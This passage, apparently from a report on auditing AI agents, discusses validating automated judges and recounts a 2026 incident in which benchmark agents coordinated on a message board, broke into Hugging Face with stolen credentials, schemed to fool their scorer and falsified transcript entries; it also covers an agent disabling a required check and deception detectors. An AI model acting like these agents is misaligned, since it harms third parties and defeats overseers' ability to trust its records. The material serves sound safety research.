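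Reviewers therefore have to read unflagged cases too. When the behaviour is rare, they can save effort by sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately and weighting the results. Adeniji and colleagues did this for a detector of "quiet replacement". Their agents solved arithmetic word problems with a calculator that the researchers had rigged to give a wrong answer 15% of the time. In a quiet replacement, the agent continues with the correct value without rerunning the calculation or mentioning that the tool was wrong.

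The researchers drew 30 of the 1,020 events that the detector had flagged and 30 of the 2,148 that it had not, then shuffled them and hid the flags. One annotator could reach a decision on 23 of the flagged events and 24 of the others.

| | Flagged by the detector | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the full set | 1,020 | 2,148 |
| Events this annotator could decide | 23 | 24 |
| Quiet replacements among them | 20 | 10 |
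| Estimated quiet replacements in the full set | 1,020 × 20/23 = 887 | 2,148 × 10/24 = 895 |

The detector's precision is 20/23, or 87%, but its estimated recall is only 887/(887 + 895), or 50%. Without the weighting, recall would have been 20/30, or 67%. The weighted estimate is fragile because each miss among the 24 unflagged events represents about 90 events in the full set. The other annotator's labels gave 75% precision and 71% recall.

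Many of the misses came from the detector's definition. In 8 of the 10 misses that the first annotator found, the agent had rerun the same calculation, which the definition excludes. If these don't count as misses, the detector's recall by that annotator's labels rises to 83%. So the validation measured both how well the detector worked and how well its definition matched a reader's understanding of the term.

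### A gate that caught nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a more serious case of missed problems in a company's own product, an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge scored every test conversation, and a separate gate decided whether it passed. The researchers compared the gate's decisions with a full human review of the transcripts.

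In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that people identified, a recall of 22% (interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The problems it missed mostly involved several turns of the conversation. For example, a customer might ask for the total, ask how much caffeine the coffee contains, and then say "just confirm my order". To tell whether the agent confirmed the right order, a reviewer has to remember what the agent proposed three turns earlier.

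The judge's notes suggest that it could follow a long conversation. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described a problem with order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The scores had no effect on the gate. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules, and none of the 125 notes led to a failure.

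A validation should therefore score the output that people will act on. If Zhang and colleagues had checked only the judge's notes, they might have concluded that the company was catching many of its problems. Their recall figures may not apply to other products, because the test conversations came from one system and included many of the situations that the gate handled worst. Only one analyst confirmed the 23 defects.

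### Correcting a count for known errors

Once researchers know a judge's error rates, they can sometimes correct a count that it produces. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of negative cases that the judge correctly leaves unreported. For the judge in the worked example, it is 169/172 = 0.9826. If that judge reported alerts in 5% of a new set of transcripts, the estimated true rate would be (0.05 + 0.9826 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.9826 − 1), or 3.9%. For a judge that misses many positive cases, the correction raises the estimate instead. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a gate has a recall of 0.2 and no false alarms, so if it reports problems in 10% of conversations, the true rate is 50%.

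The correction does not help when a gate reports no failures, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number, whatever the recall. The ordering agent's gate reported no failures in a batch with 23 confirmed defects, and no calculation based on that zero could have revealed them. The correction also assumes that error rates stay the same from one set of transcripts to the next, and it gives the number of wrong reports without identifying them.

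### Concrete events and overall judgements

Automated judges do better on some kinds of claim than on others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 randomly chosen runs of coding agents. Three annotators answered four questions about each run, and the majority answer became the label. The questions were whether the agent had read the files it needed and no others, changed its software environment more than the task required, wasted computing resources, and done what the instructions asked. The table shows how often three automated judges agreed with the majority.

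| Judge | Files read | Environment | Resources | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 70.5% |

The best judges agreed with people on more than 90% of the labels for concrete events, but all three judges fell to about 70% on whether the agent had followed its instructions. Do and colleagues explain that to answer this question, a judge must track every action through a long log and work out whether the combined result meets the task. Since the three models did about equally badly, the difficulty probably comes more from the question than from any one model.

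The high figures deserve some caution because they are raw agreement. For one of the agent systems, the judge that the researchers later used found environment violations in at most 0.5% of code-writing runs. A judge that never reported a violation could reach over 99% agreement on runs like those.

The judge disagreed with people on 28% of runs, which makes it hard to tell how much the researchers' tools and rules for reducing misbehaviour helped. With them, one agent's measured rate of failing to follow instructions fell 8 points, from 32% to 24%. If the judge made errors at the same rates with and without the tools and rules, the true improvement would be larger, because such errors shrink the measured difference. If it was more lenient when they were in use, some or all of the measured improvement could be an error. People would have to check the judge separately on runs with and without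 the tools and rules to find out.

Researchers can improve agreement between automated judges and human reviewers by splitting a broad question into several factual ones. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave agents office tasks that involved sensitive data and wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. They preferred criteria like "No API keys were disclosed in any email", which a judge can check against the text of the emails, to ones like "No sensitive information was disclosed in any email". People then reviewed a tenth of the runs and agreed with the automated judge on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's tests and 390 of 408 in South Korea's.

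These results are excellent, although the report does not say whether the reviewers were blind to the judge's verdicts. Agreement was lower for whole runs, which had about 11 criteria each. In Singapore's tests, the judge and the reviewer agreed on every criterion in 91.7% of runs. An audit report with many findings can therefore easily contain an error even when each finding is very likely to be right.

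Most of the remaining disagreements were about interpretation, not facts. In one task, an agent extracted the wrong data but put it into the correct format. One criterion covered the data and another covered the format. The judge and the reviewer agreed on what the agent had done but disagreed on whether it could meet the format criterion with the wrong content.

### When a detector follows its rule and still misleads

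A label can also fit its own definition and still mislead readers. One detector that Adeniji and colleagues built was supposed to record whether an agent had verified a result, but it looked for a calculation that the agent had already run once. In the review with visible labels, the detector and the reviewer agreed on 67 of 81 transcripts (83%), but kappa was only 0.29.

In the published counts, the reviewer found real verification in 6 of the 81 transcripts. The detector found it in 16, but only 4 of those were among the reviewer's 6, so its precision was 25%. Most of its agreement with the reviewer came from the 63 transcripts in which neither found any verification.

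In the 12 false positives, the detector correctly found a repeated calculation, but the agent was not checking anything. Some agents were stuck in a loop, repeating the same call. The detector also missed verification in two transcripts, where the reviewer counted the agent's explanation of why the tool's answer was wrong.

In another run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3 and the agent continued with 6. The detector recorded no verification, which was correct under its rule. Someone reading the label might conclude that the agent accepted tool outputs without question, when it had rejected a wrong one. The label would be less likely to mislead if it described the rule, for example "repeated an earlier calculation", and left the interpretation to the reader.

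A better rule might not solve the problem, because people also found verification hard to recognise. The two annotators judged 40 random transcripts without seeing any labels. They agreed every time on whether the final answer was right, but they agreed on whether the agent had verified anything in 30 cases, with a kappa of 0.29, which is no better than the detector's agreement with the original reviewer.

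### What this implies for motives

None of these validations had experts judge why an agent acted. The closest evidence comes from the calculator study, in which the same two people judged a fact and an interpretation of it. They nearly always agreed on which value the agent had carried forward (32 events out of 35). When they had to decide if an event counted as a quiet replacement, they gave the same answer for just 24 events out of 42, and kappa was 0.17.

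Quiet replacement is a claim about behaviour, and the researchers had given it a written definition. Identifying a motive takes more interpretation, because the reader must decide what the agent was trying to achieve. Experts who read only the transcript are therefore unlikely to agree more closely on motives than on quiet replacement. For the invoice run, they would all accept that the agent switched off the required check. They would probably disagree about whether its message to the user was misleading, and even more about whether it wanted to look successful.

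Researchers could give several experts the same transcripts and a fixed list of possible motives, and ask each expert to assign a probability to every motive. They could then show the experts the results of counterfactual tests and check whether the estimates moved closer together. Including runs from models with planted goals would also let researchers measure how often the experts were right, since experts can agree and still be wrong.

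### Why agreement is not proof

Experts can agree because they have all made the same mistake. Two experts who read only the transcript in which Claude Opus 4.5 hid search results about Anthropic might both conclude that it was protecting the company, although the internal evidence favoured the explanation that it suspected a prompt injection. Even if they judged independently, the second opinion would add little because both relied on the same misleading text. An automated judge's agreement would also add little if it had learned from human writing to share people's assumptions about why someone would hide bad news.

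Expert reviewers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read 80 conversations with the ordering agent without seeing the judge's output. The annotators agreed on 72 (kappa 0.61). One flagged 15 conversations as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. The researchers could find these misses because the other annotator had noticed the defect, but any defect that both overlooked would have counted as agreement.

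When experts disagree, the choice of ground truth can change a study's main result. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, an AI companion that kept notes about how it saw itself. A fault had prevented Lita from merging repetitive notes. To estimate how many it would have merged without the fault, they had GPT-4o judge whether one note made another redundant, then asked two people to judge 100 pairs of notes using the same instructions.

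One person called 36 pairs redundant and the other called 24 redundant, but only 9 pairs were chosen by both. Their raw agreement was 58%, almost exactly what chance would produce (kappa 0.02). Each agreed more with the judge than with the other person, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.29. This doesn't make the judge the best of the three, since its standard for redundancy may have fallen between the two people's differing standards, as Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest.

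They then used each possible ground truth to correct the judge's estimate.

| Ground truth | Estimated share of notes merged |
|---|---|
| The judge's own verdicts, uncorrected | 25.5% |
| Only the 58 pairs on which both people agreed | 37.5% |
| One person's labels | 63.0% |
| The other person's labels | 52.2% |

The common practice of using only the pairs on which people agree discarded 42 of the 100 pairs here, presumably including the hardest. An auditor that scored well on the remaining 58 might still do badly on hard cases. The researchers concluded that the question had no stable yes-or-no answer under those instructions.

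### The case for an "unresolved" verdict

Reviewers who can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" have to guess when a question has no clear answer. Ikeda and Ishikawa let each claim be supported, contradicted or unresolved, and they always give the reason for an unresolved verdict. This distinguishes claims that nobody checked from those that someone checked but could not settle.

Lita's notes included the claim that its conversations with people had changed it. The system was supposed to make such changes last by reinforcing and merging notes, but that step never worked because it used spaces to identify words, and Japanese text doesn't have them. The records therefore contradict the claim that the designed mechanism had run. Lita could still have changed in some other way, so the broader claim is unresolved. A reviewer who could only call it true or false would have had to give an unjustified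 verdict.

The verdicts for the invoice run could look like this:

| Finding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent switched off the required check | Supported | The command is in the log |
| The full test suite passed | Contradicted | The log shows that it timed out |
| The agent wanted to look successful | Unresolved | The transcript fits two other motives, and nobody has run the tests that would separate them |

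The team can also use the reason for the last verdict to decide what to do next. If the auditor had run those tests and every change had reduced the shortcuts by the same amount, the verdict would still be unresolved, but repeating the tests probably wouldn't help.

An auditor that is allowed to leave cases unresolved can inflate its accuracy by declining the hard ones. If it examines 100 possible problems, reaches a verdict on 20 and gets 19 right, its accuracy is 95%, but 80 problems remain undecided. The auditor should therefore publish the share of unresolved cases next to its accuracy.

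In data-handling tests by Baek and colleagues, the automated judge and the human reviewer disagreed about an agent that was asked to summarise a set of software issues and remove any sensitive details. The agent read only the titles, so it never saw the sensitive text. The judge marked it as safe and called its failure to open the issues an effective protective measure. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable, because the agent had never faced the risk. The researchers left such criteria out of their safety scores and reported separately how often they occurred. For one agent in Korea's tests, 19.1% of the safety criteria in one set of tasks were not applicable, so its safety score of 80.2% covered only the remaining four-fifths.

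## What did the Hugging Face investigation show about auditing motives?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Outside investigators tried to establish what goals the agents were pursuing, although nobody had planted a goal to check the findings against and there was far too much text for experts to read.

### The incident

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. A program called the scorer then checked the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the specified way, so many agents had an impossible task.

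In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a service for downloading software. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board on that service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

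Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right one without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability. They spent the next few days on large joint projects to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include.

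On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its highly persistent internal model, or HPIM. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

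### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the full chains of thought, a copy of the message board, and the accounts of nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at two million tokens each, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, with roughly $400,000 of model usage that OpenAI provided free.

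On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six.

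OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of 6 more. They estimate they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The Wilson interval for 93 out of 100 is 86% to 97%, which fits that estimate.

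The larger set changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they couldn't piece together the joint projects that led to the attack until then. Those projects became some of their best evidence of motive.

### The scorer or the answers?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. The agents hoped to find the scorer's code on Hugging Face, or records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how to fool it. Earlier accounts gave a different motive. The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the investigators published their findings, said the agents' goal was to steal test solutions.

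The order of events supports the investigators' view. The agents could already produce their flags, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board was about ways to fool the scorer.

The agents' reasoning is more direct evidence, but the two motives are harder to tell apart in it. Analysis agents read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and labelled every reason each one gave.

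| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned the scorer, and nearly all mentioned solutions or other runs. An analysis agent then picked out each agent's main reason, choosing the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other runs for about 30. If about 15 of the agents in the first group belonged in the second, the two groups would be equal. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want the record of another run to copy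 its solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. One of the main coordinators hoped to find "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", which fits either motive.

These 100 agents also joined when the attack was well under way, so the agents that started it may have had different reasons. The search for credentials began after the agent that founded the board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. The agent thought the dataset might contain useful information, which again fits both motives.

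Some agents may not have had a worked-out aim. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. Of the 533 agents already established on the board, over 90% soon joined in. Some may have done what seemed to be the next step in the situation, like the agents in Liu and colleagues' experiments that kept acting after their task had been removed.

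Other agents seemed to be acting for the group when they volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own run and whose results only others could use. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, though, because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and believed the scorer would fail them for it whatever they did next. One judged that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments called off its own attempt when it estimated the risk to its submission at more than 10%. A simpler explanation is that the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

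The evidence therefore supports the finding that most of the agents studied wanted information about the scorer. It doesn't show how much this motive mattered compared with finding solutions, following other agents or helping them.

### Tests that needed the main model

Counterfactual tests might have settled more of this. An investigator could have restarted agents from just before they joined and told some of them exactly how the scorer worked. If agents joined mainly to understand the scorer, this should have made fewer of them join. Telling others that Hugging Face held no solutions to their tasks would have tested the rival explanation, that they joined to find solutions, in the same way. Restarting agents with the credentials but without the message board would have shown how much their behavior depended on the group.

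All these tests require access to the model, but OpenAI deactivated HPIM after the incident, encrypted it and withdrew it from research use. The investigators could not query it or read its activations. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model, and it may have acted for different reasons than HPIM. They had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and the order in which they acted.

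### What the agents knew

The evidence that agents knew they were doing something unwanted is stronger. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified vulnerability, and in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack. The investigators found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

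Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and took no part in it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset from a compromised account and asked the board for permission. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering. A search of all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits. Only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

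For an agent that wrote such remarks and then joined in, the attack was a misaligned action rather than a mistake, whatever its motive. The sample is too small to show what share of the 700 this covers. In the case of Kimi K2 Thinking and the type check, investigators had good evidence of the motive but couldn't tell whether the model knew its shortcut was unwanted. Here, there was good evidence that the agents who wrote these remarks knew the attack was unwanted, but their motive was unclear.

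### Analysis by a model that took part

GPT-5.6 Sol ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. It picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions in well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked this work and read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves, but they admit they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

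Some of the errors they caught were ordinary. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Others were errors of judgement, such as Sol's tendency to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

In the clearest case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The Sol agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, which Wijk and colleagues say made its analysis substantially misleading. They asked another analysis agent to review the case, and its reading was even further from their own. It replied that the first analysis may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on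 the board had approved the change and, as far as the attacker knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent had lied. But they couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them elsewhere, and they weren't confident they would have noticed. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they worried that reading about agents colluding might make Sol more likely to collude too.

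This bias could have affected the central finding. Trying to understand a scorer sounds more like research than stealing answers does, so a reader biased in the agents' favour might choose that description when the text allowed both. The investigators don't report this effect, but they warn that Sol's summaries may be too charitable. A second set of labels, from people or from another developer's model, would have been a useful check.

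Human checking was most thorough where a right answer existed. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so an analysis agent estimated the times from clues in the text. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times and compared them with the estimates, which were off by a median of 12 seconds. They also obtained 20 correct times from OpenAI. They had no correct answers to compare the motive labels with and no time to produce any, so the precision of those labels is unknown.

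Even for simpler labels, the results depended heavily on the definition. The final search found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Some agents went beyond showing interest and falsified transcript entries, so the record doesn't match what they did. This happened in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, and the true share is probably higher because the search missed several known cases. Every falsified entry the investigators saw was a small, obvious test. They found no sign of more ambitious falsification and would have expected to see some intermediate attempts if it had happened, but they can't rule it out.

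These transcripts partly reversed the usual order of evidence in an audit, in which the log of commands is the firmest and the chain of thought is less reliable. The agents wanted to fool a scorer that they thought would read their actions, and they seemed to assume it wouldn't read their reasoning. A search for agents that planned to manipulate their chain of thought found none. Many agents wrote openly about the tampering they intended, which is how an investigator could tell that an entry was false. An agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might not be so open.

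The message board was also vulnerable to tampering, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators never saw an agent succeed in deleting or editing a message, and they think it unlikely that such changes affected the record much, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy was made.

### Was the investigation independent?

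Critics of the report have objected that OpenAI had too much control over it. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions. These didn't cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The private version of the report had over a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. In some paraphrases, they weren't sure what the original meant. This weakens findings about motive, which can depend on a few words.

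Wijk and colleagues reply that OpenAI did not pay them and that, apart from what they disclose, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and supplying the larger dataset they had asked for. But they acknowledge a conflict of interest, because METR needs good relations with AI companies and they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced their judgement calls during editing, though they stand by their substantive claims.

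That answers the objection about redaction better than the one about scope, because a statement that nothing important is missing can only cover the questions the investigators were allowed to ask. For example, OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, which might help explain why they adopted this one so quickly, but those earlier incidents were out of scope. The period from 26 June to 6 July was in scope, but the investigators saw only one transcript from it and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

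The cut-off on 13 July also excluded evidence about motive. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra described later events that she had learned about from OpenAI's own report, which came out at the same time as hers. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the old message board and took up one of its projects, replacing impossible target programs with solvable ones. They got further than the first group had. This suggests that the aim of making a cheat look legitimate was not limited to HPIM, although the later agents may have picked up the aim from the earlier messages they had read on the board.

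After OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR had called for much deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, it wanted AI companies to log every serious incident and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would examine what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Hugging Face investigation met only some of METR's conditions.

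| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
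| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to measure their influence | Outside the agreed scope |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The first row matters most for deciding between the scorer and the answers, because it would allow the tests that HPIM's withdrawal prevented. A developer may have good security reasons to shut down a model that has attacked another company, but it could still keep an encrypted copy and let investigators run it in isolation, under supervision, before deciding whether to end access to it permanently.

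## Which parts of an audit resist automation?

Some limits on automated auditing come from present tools and should shrink as models and record-keeping improve. Others remain however capable the auditor is, because the evidence doesn't exist, nobody can safely collect it, or the question is about what people want. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, a more careful model would have made fewer errors, but the investigators would still have lacked the correct answers they needed to check its findings on motive.

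### Recording and flagging

Recording is the easiest step to automate, and most gaps in today's logs are engineering problems. But no auditor, human or machine, can recover a fact that nobody recorded. So somebody has to decide in advance what to record, which means guessing which rules and motives will matter to an audit.

Models also flag runs accurately when the label is clearly defined. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge in a study of how harmful examples in a prompt can lead a model to give harmful answers on other subjects. On 320 responses, human annotators agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.92) and almost as closely with the judge (0.87). The judge had 93% precision and 85% recall.

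A better model could probably find some of the missing 15%, but people would still have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. That depends on how much harm a missed case would do and how much time the investigators have.

### Explaining a flagged run

A machine can rerun the invoice agent hundreds of times under different conditions, which few people would have the patience to do, but it is less reliable at choosing what to test. Automated investigators tend to fixate on their first idea, although running several in parallel helps.

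Less readable reasoning text would make this worse, even if monitors still worked. A monitor that could perfectly answer any yes-or-no question about an agent from its chain of thought, such as whether it falsified a result, might satisfy a developer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that it would not be enough for an investigator, who first has to think of the right question. Few people would have asked whether Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken news stories for a prompt injection if nothing had suggested it.

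Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an agent's behaviour can't determine its goal without assumptions about how the agent errs. Even a more capable auditor would need these assumptions. The essay also suggests that when an agent exaggerates its success in a single run, there may be no fact about whether it was misaligned or merely incapable, and that only a pattern over many runs would give the distinction a clear meaning.

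### Tests that the agent recognises

Experiments on motive assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, an assumption that evaluation awareness undermines. An auditor might rerun the invoice agent with the user watching and find that the shortcuts stop. The agent may have been taking them to look successful, or it may have behaved well in the rerun because it took the watching user as a sign of a test.

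In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever had written various prompts. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for prompts from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure, but rarely did so for prompts that software developers had used in real products. This shows that the model could recognise the tests when asked about the author, but it might not have thought about the author otherwise.

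A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't detected the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open models using 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tried the probes on ordinary conversations and on questions from MASK. At the best layer of each model, the probes ranked a test prompt as more test-like than an ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

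Yet GPT-5.4 judged that at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the MASK questions contained no sign of such awareness. The probe's score for a prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction in the activations did better. The probes may partly have picked up differences in style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary conversation. Still, an auditor who discards every run in which the agent mentions a test can't assume that the agent was unaware of being tested in the remaining runs.

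Newer models mention more often that they might be in a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more than earlier models. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Measurements of evaluation awareness can also conflict. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found this model voiced more awareness than its recent predecessors, while data from the automated auditor Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic concluded that Petri was wrong. That may well be right, but people had to decide which measurement to trust.

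Suppressing a model's awareness that it may be in a test doesn't settle why that awareness affects its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed it in Claude Opus 4.6, misbehaviour rose modestly, as it did with Mythos Preview. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suggests that wondering about tests may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would be just as cautious with real users, and the rise wouldn't mean that it had been behaving better because it suspected a test.

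Auditors can make tests more realistic, for instance by restarting an agent from a real transcript. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of real deployments to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. But auditors can't let an agent sabotage a real company to find out whether it would, so the stakes in such a test have to be fake, and a capable enough agent may notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

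Recognising a test doesn't always make an agent behave well. The Hugging Face agents knew they were working on a benchmark but still attacked a real company.

### Checking without an answer key

To score a deception detector, a researcher needs clear examples of a model deceiving someone and of a model not doing so. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. To label an example, the researcher has to know what the model believed and wanted, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

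Misleading behaviour may be only a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door when it just wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this or just picked up a habit of harsher wording.

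A model may also be role-playing. One MASK prompt casts the model as a guard at a secret facility who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as the guard, but wrote its answer like a novel, describing the guard's posture and adrenaline. MASK would count this as dishonest, though a novelist who writes a lying character isn't deceiving anyone.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, it almost always identified itself as Gemini once told to stop role-playing. If the Qwen prompt did change Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

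Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose a benchmark counts 100 false statements as strategic deception, but 30 of them are role-play. A perfect detector would flag only the other 70 and score 70% on recall, while a crude one that flags every false statement would score 100%.

Smith and colleagues considered five ways round the problem and found each useful but insufficient.

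| Workaround | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | The researcher still has to know what the model believes, and role-play is just as ambiguous |
| Take the labels from the chain of thought | Deception that the model doesn't write down would count as honesty, so nobody could tell whether a detector works on it |
| Train a known belief into a model | The training doesn't always work, and checking whether it did raises the original problem |
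| Study deception that arises naturally | Natural cases have more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all |
| Train the detector on simple cases and hope it works on complex ones | It might, but showing that it does requires complex cases with known answers |

They accept labels from the chain of thought for current models and don't think the difficulties are insurmountable. They are most hopeful about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. If an agent says "the tests pass", a log showing that the full suite timed out is better evidence against that claim than another statement from the same model.

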